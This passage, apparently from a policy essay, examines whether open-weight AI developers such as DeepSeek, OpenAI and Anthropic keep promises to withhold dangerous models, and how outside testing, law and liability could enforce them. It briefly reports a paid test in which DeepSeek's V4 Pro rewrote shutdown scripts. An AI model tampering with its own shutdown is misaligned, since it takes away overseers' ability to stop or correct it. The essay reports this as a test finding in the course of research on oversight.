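Meta reported that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It published detailed results in the model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised soon. The framework it cited was newer than the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. A company that can replace its framework between models can truthfully report that each model met its thresholds.

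### Has anyone withheld weights for safety?

Several developers have, but mostly for a short time or at little cost to themselves:

- OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. It then published the weights, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.
- Meta described a speech model called Voicebox in June 2023 and withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Voicebox could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. It was a research project, so Meta gave up little by keeping it private.
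- OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests and released it less than four weeks later.
- Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026.

OpenAI was willing to delay gpt-oss, but it judged the model to be below its limit, so the delay doesn't show what it would have done with a model above that limit. Özcan and colleagues add that OpenAI made this judgement without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

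There seems to be no public case of a developer finishing a leading open-weight language model, finding it too dangerous and keeping the weights private indefinitely. This may be because no model has crossed its developer's limit, or because developers adjust their limits and models to avoid having to withhold one.

One breach of an internal rule became public in April 2024, when a Microsoft team released the weights of WizardLM-2 and soon took them down, admitting that it had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already copied the weights by then, so the release could not be reversed.

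### Promises that changed

Companies have revised their safety commitments in both directions.

| Date | Company | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google | Recommended a security level for each critical capability, where its 2024 framework had left protections to be chosen case by case | More specific |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a High model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
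| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Recommended its strictest security level to the whole industry without promising to reach it alone | Looser |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some internal training to meet its safety standards | Stricter in practice |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek | Set written conditions for publishing weights | Stricter |

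Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their commitments in 2025, shortly before the commitments began to matter. Anthropic changed its standard about a week before it first applied it to a model, Claude Opus 4. OpenAI changed its framework three months before it first treated a model as High in biology. In 2024, Karnofsky had described Anthropic's policy as including a commitment to pause development and deployment if necessary to meet its own standards.

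A company learns what a rule requires in practice as it gets closer to applying it, and some early rules may have been mistaken. Both companies also made their changes public. But when a company loosens a rule just before releasing a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse. A company could remove much of the doubt by applying any looser rule only to models that it starts training at least six months after the change.

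DeepSeek's change is the largest in the table. It did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing V3.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. A year later it promised tests in four risk areas before every release.

### Escape routes in DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek could publish a dangerous model without clearly breaking its policy. Suppose its best model can carry out serious cyberattacks and is as capable as the best closed models. The policy sets no number for the red line or the required margin, so a committee of DeepSeek's own staff could decide that expert opinion now places the line higher and approve the release. DeepSeek could also wait until rivals' progress moved the model into a lower tier.

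DeepSeek's own releases can have this effect too. If it publishes a model that beats every other open model in a risk area, a later candidate that scores slightly lower can face fewer conditions, even though it is almost as capable in that area.

程 describes the policy as an internal framework that DeepSeek intends to develop over time. This is sensible for a new field, but it leaves DeepSeek free to amend a condition that becomes inconvenient. 刘 doubts more generally whether companies will keep self-imposed safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

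How much outsiders could detect varies a lot between the conditions:

| DeepSeek's commitment | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|
| Publish a model card with results and reasons for release | Yes, on the day of release |
| Compare the model with the right reference models | Largely, by repeating the tests after release |
| Test the model without server-side filters | Partly, from the results it publishes |
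| Get the committee's approval | No, unless someone inside discloses it |
| Find a margin of safety for a model at the closed frontier | No, because DeepSeek need not publish the analysis |

The conditions that matter most for a dangerous model are at the bottom of the table.

### The case for taking the promise seriously

Even vague published criteria give outsiders something to check a release against. Before December, critics could call a DeepSeek release risky but could not point to a rule it had broken. Now AISI or a university could test a new model, find that it matches the best closed models at hacking, and ask for the red-line analysis. DeepSeek would then have to explain itself or accept less trust in its next model card.

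DeepSeek has also already accepted some embarrassment by paying for the Concordia AI test in which V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts, with no veto over the findings. ChinaTechNews notes that the company's policy refers to categories of red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This ties DeepSeek to limits it did not set alone, although Concordia has both helped define the red lines and accepted payment from DeepSeek to test a model.

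A promise to stop may also be easy to keep because the company already wants to close its best models. Selling access through an API could become more profitable than publishing the weights, and the company could cite a safety policy as a respectable reason for the change. While the weights stay private, the public is equally protected whatever the company's motive. But a company that withholds weights for profit will publish them when that becomes profitable again, as Alibaba's return to open weights suggests. It may also withhold models that are safe to release.

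### Ways to strengthen a promise

A developer or a government can make a promise more credible by making breaches easier to detect or more expensive. The earlier example, in which the developer gains 40 by publishing, shows how the two interact:

| Change | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Does the developer keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | No |
| It publishes its margin, which raises *d* to 50% | 30 | No |
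| Outsiders test the model first, which raises *d* to 90% | 50 | Yes |
| The penalty *P* doubles | 25 | No |
| Liability raises *h* from 5 to 20 | 30 | No |
| It publishes its margin and the penalty doubles | 55 | Yes |

The figures are invented, but in any such example a larger penalty deters little when breaches are hard to detect. Outside testing before the weights are released therefore looks like the best first step. The sample safety framework in METR (2025) includes independent external assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a review at least once a year. Testers also need the right to publish their results before release, and others need more time to react than the four days left by the government test of Kimi K3.

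Publishing the margin is the easiest change for DeepSeek to make. The company could report the test, the red line, the model's score and the expected error without revealing how to carry out an attack. The METR sample is weaker on this point because the developer publishes summaries only "as necessary" and decides when that is. Özcan and colleagues would go further and have developers use shared standards for open release, so that no company sets its own threshold.

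A law can make a voluntary promise binding. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it does more to deter a developer from secretly breaking a promise than from openly withdrawing it.

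Liability doesn't require defining a capability threshold, because the developer pays for the harm that occurs. But a victim would have to show that an attacker used that developer's model, possibly an altered copy running on a private machine. A start-up may also go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe in full, which limits how far liability can raise *h*.

Private contracts could take effect faster. A developer could deposit a large sum with a bank and forfeit the deposit if it published weights without a certificate from an agreed tester. Investors could make part of their funding conditional on the same certificate. But many investors back open-weight companies because releases attract users, and customers who want to download the next model have even less reason to punish its publication. The right to enforce the contract should therefore belong to someone who gains nothing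 from the release, such as an insurer or a charity.

Public criticism is the weakest penalty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses an independent review panel to grade companies' safety practices, which helps people notice poor ones. But Mistral publicly missed its deadline for publishing a safety policy, with no obvious effect on its business.

### What would show that a developer had kept its promise?

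Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a developer would keep its promise under pressure. Seeing it publish models below the limit should not change their minds, since a developer of either kind would do that. Seeing it withhold a model above the limit is better evidence, but a developer that doesn't care about its promise might also withhold the model for business reasons, with probability *w*. The chance that the developer is one that keeps its promises then rises to

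1/(1 + *w*).

The chance rises only to 56% if the developer would probably have closed the model anyway (*w* = 80%), but to 95% if closing it made little business sense (*w* = 5%). The same decision would therefore be much stronger evidence from Moonshot, which needs other companies' chips to reach its users, than from Alibaba, which has its own cloud.

A promise counts as kept only if the developer published its limit before the tests and outside testers found that the model exceeded it. The developer must then keep the weights private until it meets the conditions it set, even while rivals gain users by publishing theirs.

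DeepSeek's policy makes this hard to observe, because the promised explanation comes in the model card when a model is released. If DeepSeek decided against an open release, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the model was dangerous or just unfinished. The company could solve this by publishing its reasons each time it makes that decision. It approves hosted access and open weights separately, so when a new model appears on its API without a download, it could state which risk area led it to withhold the weights. Outside testers could then use the hosted version to check that explanation.
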